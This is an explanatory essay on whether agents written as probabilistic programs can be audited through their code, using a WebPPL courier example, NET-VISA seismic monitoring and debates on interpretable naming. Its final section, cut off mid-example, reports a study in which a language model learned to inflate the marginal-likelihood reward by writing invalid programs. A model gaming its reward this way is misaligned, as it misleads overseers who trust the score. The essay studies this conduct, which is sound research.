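# Whether readable probabilistic task code makes an agent's behavior auditable

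## Agents written as probabilistic programs, and what an audit of one must establish

A probabilistic program makes random choices and lets its author condition them on observations, so the program defines a probability distribution. Since about 2008, researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence have used such programs to describe agents. The programmer writes down how the world responds to each action and how good each outcome is, often in less than a page of code, and general-purpose software then works out what an agent with those goals and that model of the world should do. An outsider can read the goals in named functions and tables, which seems to make the agent easier to audit, but how much easier depends on what happens between the written program and the action.

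### Random choice, conditioning and the inference engine

An ordinary program returns the same output every time it gets the same input. If a programmer injects noise at some point, the program instead represents a distribution over computations, as Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum explain in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*. The noise usually comes from a coin-flipping function, `flip`, where `flip(0.7)` returns "true" 70 percent of the time. The probability of an execution, which is one complete run of the program, is the product of the probabilities of its random choices. The probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all executions that end in it.

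Conditioning discards the executions that conflict with something known. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook (Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, 2017), gives the example of flipping three fair coins, conditioning on exactly two heads, and asking whether the first coin came up heads. Three of the eight equally likely executions remain, and the first coin is heads in two of them, so the probability is 2/3. A softer form of conditioning, `factor(x)`, adds x to the logarithm of an execution's probability, which multiplies its weight by e^x. If a program draws n uniformly from 0, 1 and 2 and then applies `factor(n*n)`, the weights become 1, e and e⁴, and the probability that n is 2 rises from a third to about 94 percent.

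The inference engine is the software that does this arithmetic. It accepts any program in its language and computes, exactly or approximately, the distribution that the program defines. The simplest exact method is enumeration, which goes through every possible execution and adds up the weights. The number of executions grows quickly, and twenty coin flips already produce about a million. As *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a web textbook by Goodman and Tenenbaum, points out, a single continuous quantity makes enumeration impossible because it has uncountably many values. The usual alternative is a sampler, which approximates the distribution with a finite set of random draws.

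### A courier in sixteen lines

To turn this machinery into an agent, the programmer adds a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

Take a courier with a parcel and two routes. The safe road always gets the parcel there on time, which is worth 5. The shortcut gets it there early with probability 0.99, which is worth 10, and ends in a crash with probability 0.01, which is worth −2000. In the style of WebPPL, a probabilistic language built on JavaScript, the courier looks like this:

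```
 1  var alpha = 1;
 2  var actions = ['safe road', 'shortcut'];
 3  var transition = function(action) {
 4    if (action === 'safe road') { return 'on time'; }
 5    else { return flip(0.01) ? 'crash' : 'early'; }
 6  };
 7  var utility = { 'on time': 5, 'early': 10, 'crash': -2000 };
 8  var courier = Infer({ model() {
 9    var action = uniformDraw(actions);
10    var eu = expectation(Infer({ model() {
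11      return utility[transition(action)];
12    }}));
13    factor(alpha * eu);
14    return action;
15  }});
16  sample(courier);
```

Line 1 sets the number α, which is used only in line 13. Line 2 lists the available actions. Lines 3 to 6 are the world model, which relates actions to their outcomes. The safe road leads to "on time", and the shortcut leads to "crash" one time in a hundred and otherwise to "early". Line 7 is the utility function, here a small table.

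Line 8 calls the inference engine, and everything down to line 15 is the model whose distribution the engine has to compute. Line 9 draws one of the two actions at random, with equal chances, because the program uses planning as inference, which starts from an indifferent guess about the action and then reweights the guesses by how well they turn out. Lines 10 to 12 evaluate the action just drawn. They call the engine a second time, inside the first call (nested inference), to get the distribution of utilities for that action, and `expectation` averages it. Line 13 reweights the action by its expected utility, and line 14 returns it. Line 16 then draws one action from the finished distribution, and the courier takes that action.

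The exact solution takes two lines of arithmetic:

- safe road: 1 × 5 = 5
- shortcut: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−2000) = 9.9 − 20 = −10.1

The program therefore favors the safe road by 15.1 in expected utility, and α determines how strongly this affects its choice. Drawing actions uniformly and then applying `factor(alpha * eu)` gives each action a probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility), a rule called softmax choice. With α at 1, the courier takes the shortcut about once in 3.6 million decisions. With α at 0.1, it takes the shortcut 18 percent of the time, and with α at 0, it chooses either road with equal probability.

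The agent-modeling book includes mistakes in its agents because its models are meant to infer people's preferences from their choices, and people don't always take the best action as a rational agent would. For an agent that is supposed to be optimal, the book recommends a large α. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) object to the construction itself, arguing that a modeler should state an agent's preferences as probabilities from the start, which would make exponentiated rewards unnecessary. The courier favors the safe road for every positive α, but a reader of the code should know that α is part of what the programmer specified.

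If the programmer deletes the inner call on lines 10 to 12 and changes line 13 to `factor(alpha * utility[transition(action)])`, the program still runs and reads almost the same, but it is badly wrong. The reweighting now applies to the action and its chance outcome together. Executions with a crash get a weight of practically zero, which leaves an early delivery worth 10 to be compared with an on-time delivery worth 5. The weights are 0.99 × e¹⁰ and e⁵, so this courier takes the shortcut 99.3 percent of the time. That figure is exact, so the error is in what the program was written to compute rather than in sampling.

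Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, illustrate the same mistake with Zoe, who hopes to run into Ali at one of several bars but doesn't know which he will pick. If the expectation is left out, WebPPL predicts that they will almost certainly meet. They call this clairvoyance and attribute it to the fact that WebPPL has only random variables and does not distinguish those an agent controls from those it is uncertain about. They add that even experienced programmers commonly make this kind of error.

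### Hidden states and longer plans

The courier knows its odds and decides once. Most agents of interest are worse off on both counts.

An agent that cannot observe the state of the world directly has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. After each observation, the agent multiplies its old probability for each state by the probability of that observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose, as a variant of the example, that all the risk on the shortcut comes from ice. The road is icy with probability 0.05, and a fifth of trips on ice end in a crash, while none on a dry road do, so the overall risk is still 0.01. The courier cannot see the ice but has a frost lamp, which lights up on 80 percent of icy days and 10 percent of dry ones. If the lamp is lit, the probability of ice rises to about 30 percent and the expected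 utility of the shortcut falls to −109. If the lamp stays dark, the probability of ice drops to about 1.2 percent and the expected utility of the shortcut is 5.35, slightly better than that of the safe road. The courier therefore takes the safe road when the lamp is lit and the shortcut when it is dark, because its belief has changed while its utilities have not.

When such an agent acts repeatedly, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states, actions, utilities, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for which observations each hidden state tends to produce. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The value of an action includes the value of everything it makes possible later. For an agent that sees its state, the agent-modeling book defines the expected utility of an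 action recursively, as its immediate utility plus the average expected utility of the next action in the next state. A POMDP agent must also average over its belief about the state and predict how later observations will change that belief.

The recursion has to stop somewhere, and the number of future steps a planner takes into account is its horizon. One of the book's small programs shows how much the horizon can affect an agent's choice. An agent stands at 0 on a line of whole numbers, may step left, step right or stay, and gets a utility of 1 only at 3. With four time steps to plan over, it steps right. With only three, no plan reaches the reward in time, so all options have an expected utility of zero and the agent picks among its three moves at random.

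In the naive version of that program, the tree of possible futures, and so the computation, grows exponentially with the number of steps. Storing and reusing intermediate results reduces the growth to polynomial. POMDPs are harder to solve. According to the book, even the simplest, such as repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, need time that grows exponentially or worse with the size of the problem. Exact solutions like the courier's are therefore practical only for small examples.

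### Where the practice comes from

This line of languages starts with Church, a dialect of Lisp. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues designed it so that people would no longer have to program inference by hand for every new model (*Church*, 2012). Church has a general inference procedure, `query`, which in its simplest form reruns the program until a given condition holds. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) credits Church with introducing the idea of writing probabilistic models in a language that can express any computation, and lists Venture and Anglican among its descendants.

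The Church paper already contains an agent, the player in its "red-light" game. The player moves forward one position at a time and wants to be past position 5 when the game ends, which happens at a random moment. Moving on a red light sends the player back to position 0 with probability 0.7. The computed player often moves on red near the start, where it has little to lose, less often as it approaches position 5, and much less often once past it, when moving gains it nothing. According to the paper, exact sampling with the simple version of `query` will often be intractable, so there was already a gap between what a program defines and what a machine can compute. The paper's alternative is an approximate method, a random walk through possible executions.

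WebPPL, which runs in a web browser, followed in 2014. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) used it to write agents with false beliefs and a weakness for nearby temptations, then inferred their likely preferences from their choices. One character ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character still preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 human subjects judged the same way. The online book extended this work into a course on agents, with code that readers can edit and run on the page. Later, Chandra and different co-authors designed memo, a language with built-in words such as `thinks` and `chooses`, which rejects the clairvoyant program with an error message.

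Nearly all of this work aimed to describe people. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford announced the book as a way to build richer models of human planning. A program written for that purpose is a hypothesis about someone's mind, and the researcher revises it if it predicts badly. In an audit, however, the code is supposed to govern the agent, and the auditor wants to rely on it before the agent acts.

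### What an auditor needs to know

Calling an agent "auditable" can mean that an auditor can establish what the programmer specified, what the agent will do, or why it took a given action. Arguments about readable code tend to conflate these meanings.

An auditor can find out what the courier's programmer specified mostly by reading the code. The world model is on lines 3 to 6 and the utilities are on line 7. The auditor can see that a crash counts 400 times as heavily as an on-time delivery and can take that up with the owner of the parcels. Checking whether the crash risk on the real shortcut is 0.01 would require accident records. The auditor also has to read more than the tables, because the clairvoyant version of the program has the same utilities and probabilities as the original but behaves in the opposite way.

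Predicting what the agent will do takes calculation. The courier's two sums can be done by hand. For a POMDP with a long horizon, an auditor who has understood every line of the code may still have to run a solver to find out which action the agent will choose.

Explaining an action is harder still. Suppose the courier took the safe road this morning. The code offers a good explanation, which is that the possible crash lowers the shortcut's expected utility by 20, while arriving early adds only 9.9. It also shows that the shortcut would have won if the crash risk had been below about 1 in 400, or if the crash's utility had been above −490. But these are the reasons for this morning's choice only if the courier actually computed those expected utilities. It could instead have taken the safe road because an approximate calculation happened to favor it, in which case the explanation would describe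 a computation the courier never ran.

### Written policy and executed policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent might face. A program like the courier's has two. The written policy is the one the program prescribes if inference is exact and nothing is cut short except where the code says so. Under this policy, the courier takes the safe road except about once in 3.6 million decisions. If the code fixes a value for α or a horizon of four steps, those are part of the written policy too. The executed policy is the one the agent follows with the solver it actually runs on. "Solver" here means everything that turns the program into an action: the inference engine, the planner, their settings and the available computing time.

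The courier's sixteen lines leave much of this unspecified. They call `Infer` twice without naming a method. According to WebPPL's documentation on inference, the software then uses a decision tree to choose enumeration or one of three kinds of sampling, based partly on whether it can enumerate the program in reasonable time. If a programmer chooses one of the sampling methods without specifying the number of draws, the default is 100, according to WebPPL's list of methods. The courier's two policies coincide under enumeration but may differ under sampling, because a small set of draws may contain no crash.

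A programmer can close part of the gap by specifying the solver's method in the code. The online materials *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* include a restaurant-choosing agent, much like the courier, that sets `method: 'enumerate'` in both calls. An auditor can then read that part of the solver in the code, but the agent is limited to problems small enough to enumerate.

The distinction also matters for locating errors, because an auditor who has only watched the agent crash cannot tell whether the program or the solver is at fault. *Debugging Models with Enumerative Inference*, a tutorial for another probabilistic programming system, Gen, recommends computing the exact answer wherever the problem is small enough and treating it as a gold standard for faster methods. The program is at fault if the exact answer is unacceptable, as with the clairvoyant courier, and the solver is at fault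 if the exact answer is fine but the agent does something else.

The dispute about readable task code is over whether an auditor who knows the written policy also knows the executed one. Defenders can point out that many agents share the same general solver, so engineers can test it thoroughly once and then need to check only a short program for each new agent. Skeptics reply that the solver's approximations cause larger errors in some cases than in others, and that they tend to miss rare, severe outcomes like the courier's crash. Both sides can agree that the two policies match when inference is exact and nothing is cut short, since that follows from the definitions. They disagree about how close a working agent comes to that condition, and whether an outsider could tell.

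## The case for auditing an agent through its code

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants to build general-purpose AI out of probabilistic programs. In *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds the work, he calls such systems "well-founded", meaning that people can rigorously understand how they work, what knowledge and goals they have, and what they will do. He contrasts this with deep learning, in which engineers fit millions or billions of numbers in a neural network to data, and nobody writes down the resulting knowledge or goals.

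Russell's core hypothesis is that a general-purpose system has to know things and reason with what it knows. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, a summary of the project, gives the example of the observatory that detects gravitational waves. An AI system would have to know physics to invent it, which it could not learn by looking at billions of such observatories. Russell favors probabilistic programs because they can also handle partial and ambiguous knowledge.

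His definition covers the executed policy as well as the written one, so the project supplements readable code with a theory of how to assemble agents from components and with formal verification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property.

The Probabilistic Computing Project at MIT makes a more practical case. According to NII's *ProbComp* (2026), a description of the work on a site of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, engineers can design probabilistic programs in modules, then debug and test them, and the finished programs can report what is known, what isn't, and why. *ProbComp* also reports that these programs are about a twentieth as long as what experts would write by hand and run at least as fast. The shorter code should help an auditor, but less than that figure suggests, because much of the saving presumably comes from inference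 code that the platform supplies. The auditor reads less for each new program but has to trust the platform. In the systems the group has in mind, software also learns some of the remaining code from data and generates some from descriptions in ordinary language.

### Goals on one line, beliefs on another

Someone who only watches the courier take the safe road learns little about it. If an on-time delivery has a utility of 5 and an early one 10, the choice shows only that the courier's probability of a crash, multiplied by the drop in utility from an early delivery to a crash, is more than 5. For the courier in the sixteen-line program, the product is 0.01 × 2010, or 20.1. A courier that put the chance of a crash at 50 percent and the utility of a crash at −1 would also take the safe road, because its product is 0.5 × 11, or 5.5. The owner of the parcels would want to know which courier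 she has, because the second would take the shortcut if it put the chance of a crash at 40 percent.

The crash probability and the crash utility are on separate lines of the code, so nobody could confuse them. The favorable view rests on this separation, because one person can check the probabilities and another the utilities without either having to understand the other's part. A trained network may contain something like a belief and something like a goal, but an auditor would have to find them before checking them.

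Evans and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in people's choices. In one of their examples, Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a donut store that would tempt her. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have been heading there, not knowing it was closed. The model therefore separately specifies each agent's utility function, belief, noise parameter α, discount rate k, and type. The type determines whether the agent discounts the future at all and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. Evans and colleagues report that all these agents fit in one "succinct functional program". A simplified version, without hidden states, takes about twenty lines.

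The program also shows how its parts compose. An agent with hyperbolic discounting divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. With k at 1, it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is discounted to 55. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since the discounted values are 3.44 and 3.23. On day 30, this second preference reverses, and the agent prefers the $100 available that day to $110 the next.

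To plan ahead, the agent has to predict its own later choices, so the program calls the function `agent` inside the calculation of expected utility. In the naive version the call is `agent(nextState, delay+1)`, so the agent assumes that its future self will discount from today's standpoint. Replacing `delay+1` with `0` produces what Evans and colleagues call a sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts that its future self will discount from its own later standpoint.

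Suppose that a naive agent and a sophisticated agent have the same map and the same utilities, 10 for a donut and 18 for a meal at the cafe, and that α is large enough to ignore mistakes. The donut store is three steps away. The cafe is five steps away by a road that passes the donut store and six by a road that avoids it. At the start, the donut has a discounted value of 10/4 = 2.5, the cafe by the short road 18/6 = 3, and the cafe by the long road 18/7 = 2.57. The naive agent takes the short road. One step from the donut store, the donut's value is 5 and the cafe's is 4.5, so the agent goes into the donut store. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would do the same, so it values the short road at only 2.5 and takes the long one.

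A small edit with such a large effect is convenient for someone building agents, but it may be a problem for an auditor, who could easily miss `delay+1` when skimming the program.

### Changing a number and rerunning the program

Because the parts are separate, an auditor can change one and rerun the program with the others unchanged. If p is the crash probability on line 5 of the courier program, the expected utility of the shortcut is 10(1 − p) − 2000p, or 10 − 2010p, while that of the safe road stays at 5. The two are equal when p is 5/2010, or about 0.25 percent.

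| Crash probability | Expected utility of the shortcut | How often the courier takes it (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 7.99 | 95.2% |
| 0.2% | 5.98 | 72.7% |
| 0.25% (5/2010) | 5 | 50% |
| 0.3% | 3.97 | 26.3% |
| 0.5% | −0.05 | 0.6% |
| 1% (as written) | −10.1 | 1 in 3.6 million |

The preference flips at a single value of p, but softmax choice spreads the change in behavior over a range, which an auditor would leave out by reporting only the threshold. As p rises from 0.14 to 0.36 percent, the courier's chance of taking the shortcut falls from 90 to 10 percent. With α at 10, the same change happens between about 0.24 and 0.26 percent.

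The threshold also determines how good the accident records have to be. If 1,000 trips on the shortcut included ten crashes, a 95 percent confidence interval for the risk would be roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent. That whole range is above the 0.25 percent threshold, so the auditor could approve the safe road without a more precise estimate. Someone who wanted to move the courier to the shortcut would need about 1,200 trips without a crash to show with the same confidence that the risk is below the threshold.

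The auditor can test the utilities in the same way. The preference would change if the crash risk or the crash penalty fell to about a quarter of its written size, or if the value of an early delivery rose from 10 to a little over 25. The choice is therefore most sensitive, in proportion, to the value of an early delivery. Accident records can't establish that value, so the auditor should ask the owner about it.

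A program can also be more fragile than it looks. In the variant with hidden ice and a frost lamp, the courier prefers the shortcut when the lamp stays dark, by 5.35 to 5. The code has the lamp light up on 80 percent of icy days. If the auditor lowers that share to about 78.5 percent, the preference disappears and the courier should take the safe road every day. The preference also disappears if ice occurs on 5.4 percent of days instead of 5. Few people would guess from reading the code that such small changes could alter the decision. Even with the original values, the preference is so weak that, with α at 1, the courier takes the shortcut on only 59 percent of the mornings when the lamp is dark.

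Suppose this courier crashes on the shortcut. The auditor can start by computing the program's exact answer for that morning's lamp reading. If the lamp was lit, the program gave the shortcut an expected utility of −109 and practically never prescribes it, so the fault is in the solver or in whatever passed the reading to it. If the lamp was dark, the program favored the shortcut, and the auditor checks the program's assumptions. The owner can say whether −2000 is the right utility for a crash. The auditor can use road records to check whether a fifth of trips on ice end in a crash, and test the lamp to check whether the courier's belief about ice was justified. If all three are right, the crash was bad luck. The program puts the probability of a crash on the shortcut with the lamp dark at 0.23 percent, or about one in 430 trips.

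The strongest practical argument for readable task code is that it helps engineers locate a fault, and each possible fault needs a different repair. With a neural network trained on past deliveries to choose routes directly from lamp readings, engineers could reproduce the bad decision and train the network further, but they would have no separate estimate of ice to compare with the weather. However, the procedure for locating a fault starts from the exact answer, which is rarely as easy to compute as it is in the courier example.

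### Small models and known algorithms

The courier is easy to read partly because it is small. There are two arguments that structured agents could keep some of this readability as they grow, both from comments under John Wentworth's post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. The post itself argues that readable labels make such models seem better understood than they are.

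One commenter argues that if most of an agent's computation goes into inference and planning, its world model can be much smaller than a neural network with equal performance, and its concepts can be simpler. Suppose the courier has parcels for 20 addresses and wants the shortest round. A person can check the 190 distances between the addresses against a map. A complete policy has to specify the next stop for every combination of current position and undelivered parcels, about 21 million (20 × 2²⁰) in all. A planner computes the stops it needs from the 190 distances, while a network that answers without planning has to hold the whole policy in its weights, though in compressed form.

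How far a network can compress a policy varies by task, and some networks seem to plan. Schmidt Sciences' list of papers from Russell's own project includes a 2024 study that reports evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network. The argument is therefore stronger against networks that react than against networks that search. It also applies only to the part of the agent that a person is supposed to read. The computation has moved into the solver, and an auditor of the executed policy still has to account for it.

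The other argument is meant to hold even if a big model is unreadable. Its example is a Bayes net, a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depends on its neighbors. Suppose researchers took a neural network apart and discovered that it was running a known inference algorithm on an enormous Bayes net. They would count this as great progress, even if they could not make sense of the net. Someone who builds the agent from a Bayes net and an inference algorithm knows this from the start. The commenter who began this exchange adds that structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and gives inspectors less to look at.

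If an auditor knows that the courier computes expected utilities exactly, she also knows that every extra 0.1 percentage points of crash risk lowers the value of the shortcut by 2.01, at any level of risk. More risk can therefore never make the shortcut more attractive. This follows from the form of the calculation and three numbers, so she could conclude it even if the programmer had named the outcomes with random letters. With a network that maps risk estimates to routes, she could test a thousand levels of risk and still be unsure about the ones in between. The conclusion depends on the algorithm running as described, and it may not hold on every run with an approximate solver.

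### NET-VISA, a readable model at work

Nuclear test monitoring is a case outside the laboratory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of stations records waves in the ground, the sea and the air. Software at the treaty organization's International Data Centre in Vienna marks when a wave seems to reach a station. Another program then has to work out which of these arrivals came from the same earthquake or explosion. Since 2001 the centre has used Global Association for this. NET-VISA, which grew out of a project Russell and others began in 2009, does the same job by inference in a probabilistic model.

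The model follows an order that a seismologist would recognize. An event happens at some place, depth and time, with some magnitude. Waves spread from it, with travel times taken from a standard model of the Earth. Each station detects a wave with a probability that depends on distance and magnitude, and records its arrival with a random error. Some recorded arrivals are false, and others are the trailing part of an earlier wave. The software learns most of the seismic probabilities from events that human analysts have reviewed, and updates them every week.

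Inference runs in the other direction, from arrivals to events. NET-VISA proposes events, assigns arrivals to them, tries 100 random adjustments to each event and keeps the best, and deletes events that the evidence does not support. Engineers wrote this search for this one model, so it is not a general inference engine. NET-VISA has no utility function and takes no actions, and analysts review what it finds. It is therefore evidence that a readable world model can do demanding work, but weaker evidence about readable agents.

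In an early evaluation, NET-VISA missed about 60 percent fewer events than the system then in use. In operation from July 2018 to July 2019, it found 86.4 percent of the events in the centre's final bulletin, against 69.8 percent for Global Association, so it missed fewer than half as many. Analysts begin their review with Global Association's list, which if anything should favor the older program. More than half of the events each program proposed did not match any in the bulletin (52.5 percent for NET-VISA and 55.9 percent for Global Association).

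The effect on the analysts' own output is smaller. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the analysts' fuller list, which includes events too small for the final bulletin, grew by about 4.6 percent with NET-VISA. Analysts had presumably been finding many of the other missed events by hand.

NET-VISA has been audited in a similar way to the courier. The model includes a map of past earthquakes, which makes an event more probable where earthquakes have been frequent. During the evaluation, someone asked whether it might therefore overlook an explosion in a quiet region, where a secret test might take place. The engineers could answer with a number because the map enters the calculation as a single term. For North Korea's 2013 test, this location term was −12.7 and the event's overall score was 821.5,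 so the evidence from the stations far outweighed the map. The lowest location term for any event that year was −23.8. This one clear detection doesn't show that the model would also detect a very weak explosion.

NET-VISA's engineers knew every part of the model and had written the search themselves, but they could not say for certain why it produced so many more events than Global Association in a region of the eastern Mediterranean. NET-VISA produced 3,188 events there and Global Association produced 1,478, a ratio of 2.16, compared with 1.16 worldwide. Of several hypotheses, the engineers thought the most likely was that NET-VISA made more use of auxiliary stations, including one on Crete that it tied to events 5,050 times and Global Association only 331 times. They still called for a separate study of the algorithms.

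Analysts have used NET-VISA alongside Global Association since January 2018. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) still described NET-VISA as under development. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) presents a successor, SIGVISA, which works directly from recorded waveforms instead of a list of arrivals. Its hidden variables still stand for physical quantities, such as the arrival time and amplitude of a wave. By early 2020, SIGVISA was a promising research project.

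### Capability and scale

Supporters of this approach are fairly open about how much they have yet to show. In the interview with Schmidt Sciences, Russell said a goal was to demonstrate that the approach is "both powerful and safe". The project summary calls it an alternative bet to deep learning. The five papers it lists, from 2023 and 2024, cover topics such as sampling, program synthesis and coordination, and none presents a general-purpose agent. The description of the MIT group's work at NII makes stronger claims about results so far, but it also uses the phrase "alternative shot-on-goal" and says only that much more efficient and controllable AI may be possible. The agents in Evans and colleagues' work operate on a small grid with a few restaurants. To infer the agents' preferences, the researchers replaced continuous quantities with a limited set of values and enumerated the possibilities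 exactly, which would not work for a large problem.

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, the commenter who made the small-model argument accepts that dividing an agent into separate parts may reduce performance considerably, because training the whole system for the final result is so powerful. Engineers could recover some speed by training a fast network to imitate the slow planner, but this would bring back some of the original problem, since the part that acts would again be a network. The commenter also accepts that refusing to learn the model from data will eventually limit the system. With a learned model, the advantage in interpretability becomes mostly one of degree.

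Another participant, who works on probabilistic programming, thinks readability may reduce capability in some areas, such as recognizing low-level visual patterns, but not in others, such as learning how the parts of furniture fit together. This participant argues that useful models need not be too complex to read, and cites the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and a simulator of worldwide epidemics. No one person understands all of any of these systems, but people built them and can work on them piece by piece. However, people wrote these systems by hand, and the same participant says that program synthesis, which would have to produce such models automatically, is still at an early stage.

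Another commenter argued that whether anyone can interpret a probabilistic program depends on its size. If the program needs 5 unlabeled parameters where a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If it needs a trillion where the network needs a quadrillion, it may still be easier, but nobody can interpret either. The commenter agrees that a neural network would be worse, but expects a program that models the whole world to reach the larger scale, and sees that as a reason to start working on the problem now.

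## The case that readable names hide what a model means

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that probabilistic models look readable mainly because people give their parts familiar names. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* is a small network of causes. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone runs a lawn sprinkler, and either can make the sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. He then replaces every label with a random string. The mathematics stays the same, but most readers will feel they no longer understand the model.

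Suppose that in one season it rains on 30 percent of days, the sprinkler independently runs on 40 percent, and either one always wets the sidewalk. The sidewalk is then wet on 58 percent of days, and on a wet day the probability of rain is 0.3/0.58, or 52 percent. Learning that the sprinkler ran returns that probability to 30 percent, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Wentworth notes that the same network could describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep. With the same numbers, a bad night would raise the probability of an overheated room to 52 percent, and learning that the person skipped a workout would return it to 30 percent.

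### What is left when the names go

The renaming test is older than probabilistic programming. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers to replace key names with machine-generated symbols and see whether they still admired their systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* recounts one of McDermott's examples, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind. With one name replaced, the program stores only that happiness is a G1073. Yudkowsky would scramble all the names, so that nobody could tell what the program was about. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage in which McDermott also objected to programmers calling their main loop "UNDERSTAND". He thought they should call it "G0034" and then try to convince someone that it understood anything.

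The courier from the sixteen-line program holds up better than that. Here are its world model and utility function with the names scrambled:

```
var g1 = function(g2) {
  if (g2 === 'g3') { return 'g4'; }
  else { return flip(0.01) ? 'g5' : 'g6'; }
};
var g7 = { 'g4': 5, 'g6': 10, 'g5': -2000 };
```

An auditor who also has the rest of the program can still work out that the agent will choose g3, and how much each number would have to change for the agent to choose differently. But she can't tell whether −2000 is a sensible utility for g5, because she doesn't know what g5 is. She also can't look for records that would confirm the 0.01.

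Putting the names back tells her what the programmer meant, which may differ from what the numbers measure. Suppose the programmer based the crash probability of 0.001 on insurance claims, and drivers file a claim for only one crash in four. In this program, `crash` then means a crash that led to a claim. The program gives the shortcut an expected utility of 7.99 and ranks it above the safe road. At the true risk of 0.004, the shortcut's expected utility is 1.96 and the courier should avoid it. Reading the code would not reveal the mistake, because the mismatch is between the word `crash` and what happens on the road.

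Wentworth thinks interpretability is about the relation between a part of a model and what it stands for. If researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, they have learned what that neuron stands for. To learn the same about a node named "tree", they would have to ignore the name and check, and he sees no reason why that should be easier than interpreting the neuron. He suggests it may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody assumes they understand an unlabeled neuron.

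One reply under his post is that engineers connect the symbols to the world. The value of "season" can come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, so an auditor can test the sensor. But training a network end to end can undo this connection. If the sensor sometimes fails, the network may learn to override it based on other inputs. That may make the network more accurate, but its internal value for "sprinkler" is then no longer a sensor reading that anyone can check.

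Wentworth answers that variables in large hand-written programs also stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. He adds that people cannot hand-write a system that does everything deep learning does. An equally capable probabilistic system would have to generate much of its own structure, and no engineer would have specified what the generated parts represent.

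Part of the disagreement is over the word "interpretable", as in the case of a hypothetical hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. A commenter calls it interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth calls it uninterpretable because it does not reliably track trees. For the purposes of an audit, the commenter seems right, because an auditor wants to predict such failures. But she has to read the body of the function to do so. If she read only a name like `isTree`, she would wrongly believe that the function reliably detects trees. Wentworth's argument is therefore a strong reason not to trust names, but a much weaker objection to reading code.

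The title of Wentworth's post also makes a stronger claim than he defends in the comments. There he accepts that a probabilistic model can be more interpretable than a neural network that does the same job, but maintains that the central problem, how the internal parts correspond to things in the world, is the same for both.

### A model with a billion parts

Someone can check every name in the sprinkler network or the courier program in an afternoon. One commenter imagines researchers using program synthesis to build a model of the whole world. It would have to represent that tires are usually black, that some people frown on white clothes after Labor Day, and that a certain inequality is worth trying on some type of math problem. The commenter accepts that an existing model of handwritten characters is readable, but a world model might be a billion times more complicated. If it had a billion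 parts, checking each name for ten seconds would take one person about 1,500 working years. Many parts would also have no ordinary name. For example, it's hard to say what to call the heuristics a great physicist uses when thinking about mathematics.

Hand-written systems such as game engines and epidemic simulators show that a very large symbolic model can be workable, but not that it would stay workable if it had generated its own parts. The probabilistic-programming researcher who offered these examples gives a better answer for generated models by distinguishing readable structure from readable names. Some systems search for a program that describes a series of measurements over time, assembling each candidate from building blocks such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. An analyst can then ask how probable it is that the series has a cycle. A repeating component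 repeats whatever it is called, so this kind of readability would pass Wentworth's test. However, designers must know the right building blocks in advance, and nobody has a list of them for etiquette.

The argument that structure limits what a system can compute also holds up fairly well at scale, but how much the structure rules out depends on the language. A Bayes net allows only certain calculations, while WebPPL is a full programming language in which a programmer could write a neural network. Any useful limit on programs in such a language has to come from additional rules about what authors may write.

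Labeling a billion parts may no longer be such an obstacle. The same researcher expected in 2022 that language models would supply informative names for generated code, and they now write entire probabilistic programs, with names and comments. *RefineStat* (2025), for example, has a small language model write programs under constraints that keep them valid, then regenerates parts of them to improve their statistical diagnostics. An auditor of such a program has many names to read, but no person chose them to convey a meaning, and the program may have been optimized for a score.

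### Counting a data point twice

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis* (2026), in which Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues trained a language model to write probabilistic programs and rewarded it for programs with a high marginal likelihood. This is the probability that a program gives to the observed data after averaging over its unknown parameters. It is normally a sensible score because a valid program's probabilities for all possible data sets add up to 1, so the program can give more to one data set only by giving less to others.

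A regression with a single data point shows how a program can break the budget. The program draws a slope at random and expects the measurement y to lie near the slope times x, with some noise:

```
var slope = gaussian(0, 1);
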